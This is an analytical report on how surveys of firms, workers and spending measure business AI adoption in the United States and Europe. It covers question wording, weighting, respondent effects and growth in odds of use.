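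Even if the shortfall is real, the name may not be the cause, because the Bureau also stopped sending letters on October 19. The sample that began in July had been through all six panels by then, and the Bureau returned to the first panel for its second round, which is by email only. So the last readings under "AI" include firms that replied to a letter, and the first readings under "Super Intelligence" come from firms with an email address on file. Nobody has published the effect of this switch on the AI rate. The same switch coincided with the any-function wording a year earlier, but the jump then was so large that the switch hardly mattered.

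The examples on the form also changed. The old ones are techniques, such as natural language processing, and the new ones are uses, such as "generative SI for marketing, product design, or coding". A shop owner who writes advertisements with ChatGPT is more likely to recognize that use in the new list, so the new examples probably raise the reported rate. If the Bureau changed them in October along with the name, a small net change in the rate could be the result of two larger effects in opposite directions.

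The date of that change is uncertain. When the Bureau announced the any-function wording in December 2025, the form still had the old examples. In its notice about October 19, the Bureau says only that it updated the wording because of the executive order, which concerned a name and gave no reason to rewrite a list. Phrases like "virtual SI agents" also suggest that someone replaced "AI" with "SI" in an existing list. The new examples were therefore probably added between December 2025 and October 2026. If so, they would have affected the any-function series before October 19, but not the comparison across that date. The Census files for each collection period record the question as firms saw it, so comparing them should show the exact date.

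In health care and social assistance, the rate fell from 27.6 to 24.6 percent, but the 27.6 was probably unusually high, since the rate two weeks earlier was 24.8 percent. Sector rates are based on far fewer replies than the national rate and move by a point or two between surveys by chance.

### Firms that do not know

The share of firms that can't answer changed more clearly. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that it was 13.9 percent after the renaming, up from 10 to 11 percent in late 2025. That rise of about three points is several times what sampling error could produce, but the article notes that nobody has established a link with the new name.

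| Answer | Late 2025, "AI" | October–November 2026, "Super Intelligence" |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | about 18% | 24–25% |
| Do not know | about 11% | 13.9% |
| No | about 71% | 61–62% |
| True rate if every yes and no is right | 18–29% | 24–39% |

A year separates the columns, so some of the rise may have come before October. The last survey that used "AI" suggests that this didn't happen in health care, where 27.6 percent of firms answered yes and 63.0 percent answered no, leaving 9.4 percent unsure.

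Suppose the national share of firms answering "do not know" was still 10.5 percent in early October and rose to 13.9 percent when the name changed. If users and non-users moved to "do not know" in proportion to their numbers, the yes rate would have fallen by about 0.9 points, which matches the shortfall from the trend. The new name may therefore have confused a few firms of every kind. Other explanations also fit, including that firms the Bureau reaches by email are less sure of their answers.

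The last row of the table shows the simplest way to deal with unsure firms. If none of them use AI, the true rate in late 2025 was 18 percent, and if all of them do, it was 18 + 11 = 29 percent. Economists call this range a worst-case bound. Unlike a margin of error, it doesn't narrow with a bigger sample, only with fewer unsure answers.

The published rate is at the bottom of the range because the Bureau keeps unsure firms in the denominator, which treats them as if they did not use AI. Dropping them gives 18 ÷ 89, or 20.2 percent, but this assumes that unsure firms use AI as often as firms that know. The true share may well be higher, since a person who knows of no AI in a small business usually says no, and doubt tends to arise when some software might qualify. Nobody has checked this, and follow-up calls to a few hundred unsure firms would give better evidence than this reasoning.

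The bounds are almost useless for measuring change over time. The ranges for late 2025 and late 2026 overlap, so adoption might not have risen. But that would require more than half of the unsure firms to have used AI in 2025 and none in 2026, which is hard to believe. If we assume only that unsure firms were about as likely to use AI in both years, adoption clearly rose.

The upper bound also has a weakness, because it assumes that every no is correct. The Bureau's interviewers met people who answered no but were using AI. If 5 percent of the firms that answered no in late 2025 were wrong, the upper bound would rise from 29 to about 32.5 percent.

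### One word or a list

Other surveys start from different questions, and some of the distance between their results comes from that alone. The main designs compare as follows.

| Survey | What the agency asks about | Period |
|---|---|---|
| BTOS main question | AI, with a few examples, in any business function | Last two weeks |
| BTOS AI supplement, 2025–26 | AI in each of 15 named business functions | Last six months |
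| ABS, 2023 round | AI, with a definition | 2020 to 2022 |
| Eurostat enterprise survey | Each of several named AI technologies | Current use |
| Statistics Canada, 2024 and 2025 rounds | AI in producing goods or delivering services | Last 12 months |

The Canadian question in those two rounds resembles the one the Census Bureau stopped using. Comparisons between Canada and the United States after November 2025 therefore have to account for differences in both scope and period.

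When a survey asks about "AI" without defining it, each respondent decides what counts. In its 2019 and 2023 rounds, the ABS defined AI as a "branch of computer science and engineering devoted to making machines intelligent", which gives little help to a respondent deciding whether new scheduling software counts. The longer version on the form adds speech recognition, machine vision and machine learning, with examples such as digital assistants and sales forecasts. The definition in the first BTOS supplement is too broad. Its list of AI types includes "data analytics", which a generous reader could take to include a spreadsheet. As Goldschlag observes, a definition can be too technical to understand, too narrow or too broad, and each fault distorts the measured rate of AI use.

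Eurostat avoids the term "AI" where it can. National agencies in Europe ask about each technology separately and describe it by what it does, such as analyzing written language, recognizing speech, generating text or code, or identifying objects in images. An enterprise that uses at least one counts as an AI user. The list reminds respondents of technologies they would have forgotten, and it lets the survey count firms that have an image-recognition system but don't think of it as AI. The ABS took a similar approach in its 2018 and 2021 rounds, asking separately about machine learning, machine vision and other technologies.

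When a survey lists specific technologies, the rate depends on the length of the list. The executive survey that Yotzov and colleagues describe covers technologies from language models to robotics and autonomous vehicles. Among US firms, Goldschlag reports, 54 percent used language models to generate text and 78 percent used at least one technology on the list. Because the same executives answered in the same survey, the 24-point difference comes entirely from the breadth of the definition. Adding an item to the list can raise the rate but not lower it, so an agency that wants a comparable series must treat a list as carefully as a single question. A list also misses any kind of AI that the agency did not think to include.

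The second BTOS supplement uses a different kind of list. The Bureau asks about 15 business functions, including human resources, purchasing and legal work, and lets firms answer yes, no or don't know for each. This addresses the problem found in the interviews, where people forgot about the hiring tool until someone asked. The supplement also asks separately whether employees used AI to help with tasks such as writing emails or summarizing documents. The separate question matters because, when one salesperson has a personal ChatGPT account, some people will answer yes to the main question of whether "this business" uses AI and others will answer no.

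### Two weeks or twelve months

A survey that asks about a longer period counts more firms as AI users, and how many more depends on how regularly firms use AI. If 15 percent of firms use AI all the time and another 10 percent use it occasionally, with a one-in-ten chance in any given two weeks, the result for a two-week question is 15 + 1 = 16 percent. A year contains 26 two-week periods, and the chance that an occasional user never uses AI in that time is 0.9 to the power of 26, or about 6 percent. The result for a twelve-month question is therefore 15 + 9.4 = 24.4 percent.

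If all the occasional users became regular ones, the two-week rate would rise from 16 to 25 percent, while the twelve-month rate would rise only from 24.4 to 25 percent. Both rates would be correct, but the two-week rate depends partly on how often firms use AI. Some of its rise since 2023 may therefore come from firms that had already tried AI and started using it every week. The twelve-month rate is better for estimating how many firms have ever started using AI.

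The 2023 ABS asked about a three-year window that closed in December 2022, a month after ChatGPT appeared, so for most of that time hardly anyone had generative AI. Goldschlag's 6 percent for that round also includes firms that were only testing AI. For both reasons, it is not directly comparable with a BTOS rate.

Memory errors are less of a concern when a question covers two weeks than when it covers a year. People forget minor uses from months ago, and they also mistakenly include memorable events from before the period asked about. These errors partly offset each other, but nobody knows by how much for AI use.

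### AI inside other software, and the person with the form

Machine learning is the first example of AI on the Bureau's original list, and it filters spam from nearly every business's email. If respondents took the question literally, almost every firm with an internet connection would report using AI, and a rate close to 100 percent would be uninformative. The survey is useful only because people read the question loosely and answer about the AI they recognize as AI.

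Goldschlag notes that surveys can underestimate AI use when firms don't notice the AI in their software. But reported use can also rise without any change in the technology. If a supplier renames the "smart suggestions" in its accounting package an "AI assistant", a customer may switch its answer from no to yes while running the same code. Goldschlag adds that people's understanding of the term "AI" shifts as the technology spreads, so agencies may have to revise their questions, and each revision risks another series break. The Bureau's latest examples are an improvement because they direct people toward things a firm does deliberately, such as forecasting or customer service.

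The answer may also depend on who responds. The Bureau's invitation might reach a junior employee, and one argument for surveying executives, as Yotzov and colleagues do, is that they see more of what the firm uses. Bonney and colleagues tested this by comparing BTOS replies from owners and top executives with those from other staff, including administrative support. According to Goldschlag, their results suggest that the respondent's position could account for only a modest difference in the overall rate. Goldschlag adds that leaders of smaller firms are more likely to fill in the form themselves. Most firms are small, so poorly informed junior staff can't explain much of the gap between 18 percent in the BTOS and 78 percent in the executive survey.

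The problem is harder in large firms, and seniority doesn't solve it. A respondent can truthfully answer yes after hearing of a single use anywhere in the company, but can truthfully answer no only by knowing that there is none. If one of a company's ten departments uses AI and the respondent knows two departments well, the chance that the respondent knows about the AI is one in five. Otherwise a careful respondent answers "do not know" and a hurried one answers no, and either way the published rate is too low. A chief executive may know more departments but less about which software the staff in each one use. The supplement's grid of functions handles this better, because a respondent can answer yes for marketing and "do not know" for legal work, and the firm still counts as a user.

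## Why surveys of firms, workers and payments disagree

Even with its broader wording, the BTOS put AI use in late 2025 at about 18 percent, while the Atlanta Fed's survey of executives that November put it at 78 percent. Earlier American surveys also disagreed. Crane, Green and Soto (2025) compared them in *Measuring AI Uptake in the Workplace*, covering 16 surveys by Allen's count. In mid-2024, surveys of firms gave rates from 5 to about 40 percent, and surveys of workers gave 20 to 40 percent. They concluded that differences in measurement explain part of the spread.

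The 18 percent and 78 percent figures are the hardest to reconcile, because both describe firms. The best-known explanation is that they are weighted differently, and simple arithmetic shows how much of the gap this explains.

### Weighting by employment

About 95 percent of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, but firms with 250 or more account for 56 percent of jobs. The table combines these shares, which Allen takes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, with approximate BTOS rates for autumn 2026.

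| Employees | Share of firms | Share of jobs | Firms using AI | Points added to firm-weighted rate | Points added to employment-weighted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95% | 26.6% | 22.6% | 21.5 | 6.0 |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 27.9% | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 33.5% | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 40.7% | 0.4 | 22.9 |
| All | 100% | 100% | | 23.1 | 34.2 |

Each entry in the last two columns is a share multiplied by a use rate. The smallest firms add 0.95 × 22.6 = 21.5 points to the firm-weighted rate but only 0.266 × 22.6 = 6.0 points to the employment-weighted one. So the firm-weighted rate is close to a rate for small businesses, while two thirds of the employment-weighted rate comes from the largest class. (The 23 percent is a point or two below the rate the Census Bureau published that autumn, a small mismatch for a calculation from four broad classes.)

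The BTOS is poorly suited to employment weighting because few of its replies come from large firms. In late 2025, firms with 250 or more employees sent about 440 replies in each two-week period, only 2.2 percent of the total. The AI use rate for these firms therefore has a margin of sampling error of about 4 percentage points, which contributes roughly 2 points of error to the employment-weighted total.

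Weighting by jobs raises the rate from 23 to 34 percent, still far below 78 percent. Even if every firm with 250 or more employees used AI, the weighted rate would be only 67.5 percent.

The 78 percent is also a year older than the rates in the table. In late 2025 the BTOS rate was about 18 percent for all firms and about 30 percent for the largest, which gives an employment-weighted rate of about 25 percent. The true figure could be nearer 30 percent, because the largest of the four size classes includes both firms with 300 employees and firms with 300,000, and the biggest firms probably use AI more.

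The calculation also works from the other end. The Atlanta Fed publishes a second figure, 69.4 percent, in which every respondent counts once. This is not a firm-weighted rate for the country, because nearly half of the respondents come from firms with 100 or more employees, compared with 2.4 percent of American firms. But the two figures together allow a rough estimate. Suppose that firms with fewer than 250 employees all have the use rate *a*, that larger firms have the rate *b*, and that the survey's weights match the national job shares. Then

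0.726*a* + 0.274*b* = 69.4

0.438*a* + 0.562*b* = 78

The solution is *a* = 61 and *b* = 91, so about 61 percent of all firms would be using AI. If the rate for firms with 100 to 249 employees is halfway between the two, the share of all firms is about 57 percent.

Allen thinks weighting and sample composition probably drive a considerable share of the gap between the two surveys, but that seems to overstate their effect. Weighting accounts for 7 to 12 of the 60 points between 18% and 78% if one starts from the BTOS, and for roughly 20 if one starts from the executive survey. After either adjustment, the executives' rate is still about three times the Census Bureau's.

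### The survey of executives

The 78 percent figure comes from the American part of a four-country project. Between November 2025 and January 2026, Yotzov and colleagues asked executives the same questions through four existing panels, run by the Atlanta Fed, the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and Macquarie University in Australia. In the United States and Britain, the organizers recruit executives by telephone, confirm their position and company, and do not pay them. The American panel provided 1,032 answers on AI, the German one about 2,500 and the Australian one 602.

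Across the four countries, an average of 69 percent of respondents reported that their firms used at least one technology on the survey's list. The share was 78 percent in the United States, 71 in Britain, 65 in Germany and 59 in Australia. Text generation with language models was the most common use, at 41 percent. About 30 percent used machine learning on data, and 3 percent used autonomous vehicles. Seventy-five percent expected to be using some form of AI in three years.

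Yotzov and colleagues describe these as percentages of firms, but the rates are weighted by employment, so larger firms count for more. A reader who takes "69 percent of firms" literally will greatly overestimate how many small businesses use AI.

To validate the panels, the researchers compared ten years of American and British executives' answers about sales and employment with official statistics, and found that the two moved closely together. The executives also forecast their own firms' growth fairly well. These checks suggest that the respondents are real executives who know their businesses, but they don't show whether the panels measure AI use accurately, because a panel with too many AI-using firms could still track national output well.

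Overrepresentation of AI users in the panel is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Under the odds formula for nonresponse, the employment-weighted BTOS rate of 25 to 30 percent would become 78 percent only if AI-using firms were about 8 to 11 times as likely as others to take part. That is hard to believe of a panel that dates from 2014 and mostly asks about sales, prices and hiring. Some overrepresentation is plausible, since executives who agree to fill in a monthly online survey may also be more inclined to try new software.

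### What counts as use

More firms report using AI when they are shown a list of technologies than when they are asked a single question, and Census Bureau data give a rough idea of the difference. The Bureau's first AI supplement listed 18 AI technologies and asked firms about the last six months. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) finds that 8.8 percent of firms reported using at least one of them, compared with 5.0 percent that reported using AI on the standard two-week question at the same time.

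The odds of answering yes were therefore about 1.8 times as high with the list and the longer period. The same effect two years later would raise the employment-weighted BTOS rate for late 2025 from 25–30 percent to 38–44 percent. This is a crude extrapolation, because the production wording was still in use in 2023–24 and the supplement changed two things at once. Still, this adjustment closes more of the gap than weighting does.

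Bick and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from European data. Eurostat records both whether a firm uses any of eight listed AI technologies and whether it uses AI in production. Across Europe, the first rate is about five times the second. From the 7 percent of American firms that used AI in production in early 2025, Bick and colleagues project that 34 percent would have reported AI use on the European list. Months later, the actual American rate under the any-function wording was 17 percent. But the projection is shaky. The same method applied to October 2025 gives 45 percent, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). American firms may divide their AI use between production and other work differently from European ones.

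Respondents also differ over how much AI use is enough to report. The Census Bureau's researchers originally worded the BTOS question conservatively, to capture significant use, and Allen suggests that firms may still read the new wording that way. An accountant who occasionally asks a chatbot to tidy up a letter might answer no to the Census Bureau but tick "text generation" if given a list. *Survey Evidence on Firm AI Adoption and its Implications*, a Bank of Canada paper on a December 2025 survey of business leaders, reports that personal use of AI was widespread but adoption for production was limited, so the same person can answer yes or no depending on which kind of use the question covers.

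### Executives and other respondents

Yotzov and colleagues have a different explanation for the gap. They doubt that BTOS respondents, who are typically not executives, know what their firms use. If uninformed respondents admit that they don't know, this can explain only part of the gap. Counting every "do not know" answer as yes raises the BTOS estimate for late 2025 to 29 percent, about half of what the executives' answers imply.

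Germany provides a better test, because Eurostat's questionnaire there also uses a list and specifies a senior respondent. This is a decision maker responsible for information technology or, in smaller firms, the managing director or owner. Still, the official German rate for 2025 was 26 percent, against 65 percent in the Bundesbank panel. For text generation, the rates were 9 and 46 percent. Bick and colleagues conclude that uninformed respondents are a weak explanation for the gap.

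Timing and weighting explain part of the German gap. Eurostat's figures describe early 2025 and the Bundesbank's describe January 2026. British executives reported a rise from 61 to 71 percent over roughly the same period, so timing might account for 10 points. Weighting might account for another 9 to 20 points, judging from the American figures. Subtracting both from the Bundesbank's 65 percent leaves 35 to 46 percent, which is still 9 to 20 points above the official rate, even though the two surveys asked similar questions of similarly senior respondents.

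Bick and colleagues suggest that the order of the questions may explain some of the remaining difference. The executives first report how often they personally use AI in a typical week, then what the firm uses. Someone who has just reported using Microsoft Copilot for an hour a week may be reluctant to tick "No AI technologies" for the firm.

The British results suggest this doesn't affect everyone. In late 2025, 75 percent of the British executives used AI themselves and 71 percent said their firms did. If both figures are weighted the same way, at least 4 percent used AI at work but said their firm used none. Asking half of a panel the two questions in reverse order would be an inexpensive way to settle the matter.

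Social pressure might also raise the rate that executives report. Allen notes that staff may have hidden their use in the early days of chatbots, when companies worried about data leaks, while senior leaders now face pressure to show that they are using AI to become more efficient. The main hint Allen offers is that executives in the four countries expect AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7 percent over three years, while American employees expect it to add 0.5 percent. But these are forecasts, and executives could be right or wrong about them without exaggerating their current use of AI.

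Of the same executives, 89 percent said AI had not changed their firm's productivity over the past three years, and 28 percent said they never use it themselves. People who felt obliged to sound keen on AI would be unlikely to give those answers. Social pressure may add a few points to reported AI use, but it is probably one of the smaller causes of the disagreement.

### Asking the workers

The 41 percent comes from the Real-Time Population Survey, which the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming use to track generative AI. The survey is conducted online among Americans aged 18 to 64, and usually gets 5,000 to 6,000 responses per quarter to its AI questions. The economists define generative AI, name ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples, and then ask, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" They based the question on one about computers that the government asked households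 between 1984 and 2003.

They also copy much of the government's main household survey, the Current Population Survey, often word for word. This lets them weight their respondents to match the official sample and check their results against official figures. Their estimates of employment, hours, earnings and working from home come close to the official ones, even on measures that the sample design did not target. These checks matter because the respondents come from a commercial online panel. Yotzov and colleagues distrust paid panels for surveying executives, since people may pose as executives to qualify for the payment. The risk is smaller in a survey of ordinary workers, because people have less reason to pretend.

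The time period that the question covers explains little of the difference from the BTOS. In November 2025, 40.7 percent of workers said they used generative AI for their jobs, and 35.2 percent said they had done so in the previous week.

The order of questions matters here too. Until mid-2025, the economists first asked people whether they had heard of generative AI and asked about use only if they had. In August 2025 they randomly assigned some respondents to a version that skipped the first question, and more of those people reported using it, probably because some respondents to the original version said they had never heard of generative AI to avoid further questions. Bick and colleagues saw the same pattern in early 2026 and now adjust for it. With the adjustment, they estimate from their international survey that 43 percent of American workers used generative AI in January and February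 2026.

If a firm counts as a user whenever any of its staff use AI for work, the share of workers whose employer uses AI can't be smaller than the share of workers who use it. Yet the BTOS's employment-weighted rate for late 2025 was 25 to 30 percent, while 41 percent of workers used generative AI, which is only one kind of AI. The worker survey includes government employees and the BTOS doesn't, but that would explain the difference only if government employees used AI far more than other workers.

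So at least one worker in ten was using generative AI at work for an employer that the BTOS would have classified as a non-user. Firms evidently either do not know about some of their employees' chatbot use or do not count it.

The Atlanta Fed's figures narrowly pass the test. The executives it surveyed put 54 percent of the labor force in firms that use language models, while 41 percent of workers use generative AI. Allen finds the small gap unsurprising, because an employment-weighted firm rate should be somewhat higher than a worker rate. But the gap may be too small. If all the workers using generative AI were in those firms, 76 percent of the firms' staff (41/54) would have to use it. That share is high for companies with warehouses and shop floors, so many of the users probably work at firms whose executives did not report using language models. On this evidence, the 54 percent is more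 likely too low than too high.

### Following the money

Spending is another way to measure adoption. In the Richmond Fed's *CFO Outlook for 2026* (2025), a survey of finance chiefs, over half of firms said they had spent money on AI in the past year. These replies are self-reported and unweighted. Ramp's AI Index instead uses card payments and bills from Ramp's customers to measure how many of them pay for AI.

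The index passed one half in March 2026, reaching 50.4 percent against a Census figure of 18.9 percent, according to Ramp's *Business Spending Report* (2026). TechInformed reported 56 percent for July, when the Census figure was 22 percent. Some of that rise may come from a change Ramp made to its method in June to capture more of what large companies spend with OpenAI and Anthropic. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that the index was still above one half in September.

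The index covers only Ramp's customers, more than 70,000 companies by mid-2026, although Ramp and the St. Louis Fed both write as if it covered American businesses in general. Ramp itself says its customers are more "tech-forward" than the typical firm. In Ramp's *As AI adoption crosses 50%, the tokenmaxxing economy splits off and up* (2026), 80 percent of the customers with venture capital funding paid for AI. Such firms are a tiny part of the American economy, but they are likely to sign up for new financial software.

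A different mix of industries can't account for the gap. In the spring of 2026, the lowest rate in any sector that Ramp tracks was 28 percent, for hotels and restaurants, so no reweighting could bring the total below 28 percent. The BTOS rate for hotels and restaurants was about 8 percent at the end of 2025. The gap must therefore lie within industries. A restaurant group that manages its spending through Ramp probably has an office, a finance manager and several sites, unlike a family diner.

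Ramp argues that true adoption is likely even higher than its index, because the index misses free tools and employees' personal accounts. It also misses AI features inside other software. The argument is sound for Ramp's own customers, but it doesn't carry over to the whole country. Among all American firms, the missing free users push the estimate down and the unusual customers push it up, and the second effect could easily be larger. (A payment is also not proof of use, since a company may go on paying for a subscription that nobody opens.)

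Only 56 percent of Ramp's customers were paying for AI, which does not support the statement in its *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* that the share of businesses using AI is "rapidly approaching 100%".

### Growth rates agree better than levels

Crane and colleagues noticed that every survey with readings over time indicated rapid growth in AI use. Later data do too, and the growth rates are closer to each other than they first appear.

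| Measure | Period | Change in rate | Odds of use multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTOS, production wording | Year to September 2025 | 5.7% to 9.6% | 1.8 |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Year to November 2025 | 31.0% to 40.7% | 1.5 |
| British executives | Early to late 2025 | 61% to 71% | 1.6 |
| Ramp AI Index | Year to March 2026 | 35% to 50.4% | 1.9 |

The Ramp index grew about four times as fast as the BTOS rate in percentage points, but at almost the same pace in odds. We would expect this if the sources differ mainly in how easily a firm or worker counts as a user, and if that difference stays roughly constant. The match is loose, since the periods differ and the British row covers only about nine months. Still, all four sources show AI use spreading at similar rates in odds, though they give different estimates of how common it is.

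### Which measure answers which question

The BTOS is the best source for the share of American businesses that use AI, as Allen concludes. It is the only one of these sources with a sample representative of the country's firms. Because respondents leave out minor uses, its rate is better read as the share of firms that knowingly use AI as a business. The share of firms where anyone uses AI is certainly higher.

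The Real-Time Population Survey is the natural choice for measuring the share of people who use generative AI in their work, since it asks them directly. Bick and colleagues consider their estimates a lower bound, because a worker may not notice the AI in a search engine or an office program.

The share of workers whose employer uses AI is the least certain of these quantities. Estimates for late 2025 range from 25–30 percent, based on BTOS rates, to 78 percent, based on the executives' answers. Allen treats the 78 percent as a good upper bound on access to AI tools at work. The 41 percent of workers who said they used generative AI is a reasonable lower bound. The BTOS-based estimate is therefore too low, unless one counts only the use that firms recognize. A sensible range is 41 to 78 percent.

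Ramp's data are best for questions about its own customers' spending, such as which AI companies are gaining business and how quickly budgets are growing. Even careful reweighting would not be enough to estimate a national adoption rate, because weights cannot make the data represent businesses that would never become Ramp customers.

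## Adoption rates in the United States, Europe and elsewhere

Official data on AI use by American firms start with the 2018 ABS, which the Census Bureau sent to 850,000 firms. The Bureau asked about five technologies: machine learning, machine vision, natural language processing, voice recognition and automated guided vehicles, which are driverless carts that move goods around factories and warehouses. McElheran and colleagues found that fewer than 6 percent of firms used any of the five. Weighted by employment, the rate was just over 18 percent.

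The table sets that result beside the main American readings since. All of them are firm-weighted.

| Survey | What the Bureau asked about | Period covered | Share of firms using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABS, 2018 round | Any of five AI-related technologies | 2017 | under 6% |
| ABS, 2019 round | AI, with a definition | 2016–2018 | about 3% |
| ABS, 2023 round | AI, with a definition | 2020–2022 | about 6%, including firms only testing it |
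| BTOS | AI in producing goods or services | Two weeks in September 2023 | 3.7% |
| BTOS | Same | Two weeks in February 2024 | 5.4% |
| BTOS | Same | Two weeks in September 2024 | 5.7% |
| BTOS | Same | Two weeks in September 2025 | 9.6% |
| BTOS | AI in any business function | November 3–16, 2025 | 17.3% |
| BTOS | Same | September 21–October 4, 2026 | 24.6% |
| BTOS | "Super Intelligence" in any business function | October 19–November 1, 2026 | 25.0% |

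In the last column, AI use halves between the first two ABS rounds and drops again in 2023 because the surveys measured it differently, not because firms were giving up AI. The 2018 list counted companies with a driverless cart or a voice-operated phone menu, many of which would not have described themselves as AI users when the Bureau asked about "AI" a year later. The 2023 ABS covered three years, while the first BTOS reading covered two weeks. The American surveys therefore can't show how much AI use grew between 2017 and 2023. It probably grew little late in that period, since the European series, which kept its method, barely changed between 2021 and 2023.

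The 2018 result does show how concentrated early AI use was, with an employment-weighted rate about three times the firm-weighted one. In autumn 2026, by the earlier calculation from BTOS figures, it was about one and a half times as high (34 against 23 percent). Some of the drop in this ratio arises because the BTOS groups together all firms with 250 or more employees, so its figures don't show how much the very largest use AI. But AI use has probably also become less concentrated, since in 2017 a firm generally needed engineers to use machine learning, and now a business with three employees can use a chatbot.

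### The American fast survey since 2023

When the Bureau first put the AI question on the BTOS, 3.7 percent of businesses said they used AI, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026). Bonney and colleagues (2024) tracked the first six months of readings, which ended at 5.4 percent in February 2024. They also reported that about 6.6 percent of firms expected to be using AI by early fall. The actual rate that September was 5.7 percent, so some of the firms that planned to start had not done so.

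Growth then picked up, and the old series ended at about 10 percent. The any-function series that replaced it has run long enough to show a trend. Single readings vary by a few tenths of a point, so each average below covers six readings, one from each of the survey's six panels. The two-weekly readings come from Kent Applied's tabulation.

| Period firms answered about | Average share using AI | Change from previous average |
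|---|---|---|
| November 3, 2025–January 25, 2026 | 17.9% | |
| January 26–April 19, 2026 | 18.9% | +1.0 points |
| April 20–July 12, 2026 | 20.8% | +1.9 points |
| July 13–October 4, 2026 | 23.3% | +2.5 points |

AI use is accelerating, and by much more than sampling error could produce in averages of this size. The odds that a firm uses AI also rose faster at each of the three steps, by 7, 12 and 16 percent. The last average comes from the new sample of 1.2 million businesses, but differences between the old and new firms don't seem to explain the increase. The final reading from the old sample was 21.5 percent and the first from the new one was 21.8, an ordinary two-week change, and the rate kept climbing afterward.

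The Census Bureau's own account, which ends at 19.8 percent, agrees with these figures where they overlap. (The Bureau dates that last reading May 3, when it stopped collecting answers. Kent Applied dates the same reading April 19, the last day that firms were answering about. Anyone who combines the two sources should check which date they are using, or they will count some readings twice.)

At the end of 2026, then, the standard official answer for the United States is one firm in four.

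### The European record

Eurostat's series is shorter than the Census Bureau's but much steadier. The EU-wide rate for enterprises with 10 or more employees was 7.7 percent in 2021, 8.1 percent in 2023, 13.5 percent in 2024 and 20.0 percent in 2025, according to The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat* (2025). There is no figure for 2022.

Nearly all of the growth came after the 2023 survey. The odds that a firm used AI rose by about 6 percent from 2021 to 2023, then by 77 percent from 2023 to 2024 and by 60 percent from 2024 to 2025. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, a few months before agencies collected the 2023 answers, and evidently most firms had not yet started using it.

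Adoption rates vary widely across the EU. In 2025 the rate was 42 percent in Denmark, 37.8 percent in Finland and 35 percent in Sweden, but 8.4 percent in Poland and 5.2 percent in Romania, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. Austria's rate was 30 percent, according to News.at's *Österreichs Unternehmen bei KI-Nutzung im EU-Spitzenfeld* (2026), and Italy's was 16.4 percent, according to Gruppo TIM's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026).

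Eurostat released the 2025 figures on December 11, 2025. As of early December 2026, it had not released the EU-wide rate for 2026, but several national agencies had published results from their parts of the survey.

| Country | 2025 | 2026 | Odds of use multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 42% | 59% | 2.0 |
| Finland | 38% | 55% | 2.0 |
| Norway | about 30% | nearly 50% | about 2.2 |
| Germany | 26% | 37% | 1.7 |
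| Latvia | 12.2% | 18.5% | 1.6 |

The Danish figures are from the national statistics office, as reported in the newspaper B.T.'s *Danske virksomheder bruger i stigende grad kunstig intelligens* (2026). The Finnish figures are from the national statistics office's release, Tilastokeskus' *Tekoälyteknologioita käytti 55 % yrityksistä vuonna 2026* (2026), and the German figures are from Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). Norway is outside the EU but takes part in the survey, and Digi.no's *KI brukes i nesten alle hjem og i fem av ti bedrifter* gives rounded Norwegian rates. The Latvian figures are from Centrālā statistikas pārvalde's *Uzņēmumos pieaug mākslīgā intelekta izmantošana* (2026). Spain's national statistics office, INE, put the country's rate at 33.6 percent for the first quarter of 2026 in *Encuesta sobre el uso de TIC y comercio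 electrónico en las empresas*.

These early results allow a guess at the EU-wide rate for 2026. Starting from 20 percent, or odds of 0.25, the rate would reach 29 percent if the odds grew by a factor of 1.6, as in Latvia, and 33 percent if they doubled, as in Denmark and Finland. It will probably be nearer the bottom of that range, because the EU figure counts every enterprise equally and Germany has many more enterprises than the Nordic countries. A rate much below 27 or above 35 percent would mean that the early-reporting countries are a poor guide to the rest.

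Norway's growth in AI adoption doubled in pace, from about 10 percentage points a year between 2023 and 2025 to almost 20 in the latest year, according to its statistics office. The odds of a firm using AI grew more steadily. They roughly doubled every year from 2023 to 2025 and slightly more than doubled in the latest year. Denmark's growth was even more regular. Its rate was 15 percent in 2023, so the odds roughly quadrupled in the two years to 2025 and then doubled again. This pattern fits an S-curve nearing its middle, where yearly gains in percentage points get larger while the odds grow at a steady rate.

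The countries with the lowest adoption rates are not catching up. Bulgaria's rate rose from 3.6 percent in 2023 to 6.5 percent in 2024 and 8.55 percent in 2025. Between 2024 and 2025, the odds that a firm used AI grew by 35 percent in Bulgaria, compared with 60 percent in the EU.

In a Eurobarometer poll that the European Commission published in October 2026, 42 percent of small and mid-sized firms reported using AI and "algorithmic management" (The Brussels Times, *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters*, 2026). Algorithmic management means digital systems that help managers set tasks and schedules or monitor performance. Because these systems only sometimes involve AI, the 42 percent is not an AI adoption rate and does not show that adoption has doubled from Eurostat's 20 percent.

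### Britain and Canada

The British government has at least three surveys that measure AI use by firms, and each one gives a different rate.

| Survey | Firms covered | When | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business Insights and Conditions Survey (ONS) | All sizes | Late December 2025 | 25% |
| Same | 10 or more employees | Mid-2026 | 35% |
| Artificial intelligence adoption research | UK businesses, by telephone | January–April 2026 | 32% |
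| UK Business Data Survey | Businesses that handle digitised data | 2025–26 | 41% |

The 25 percent comes from ONS's *Business insights and impact on the UK economy* (2026) and is 15 points higher than when the ONS first asked in September 2023. The 35 percent, up from about 12 percent in late 2023, is an ONS figure that Mitchell reported in July in *AI adoption rises in UK without widespread job losses* (2026). The 35 percent series is the closest British match to Eurostat's, because it has the same size cutoff and also uses a list of technologies, and it puts Britain near Germany.

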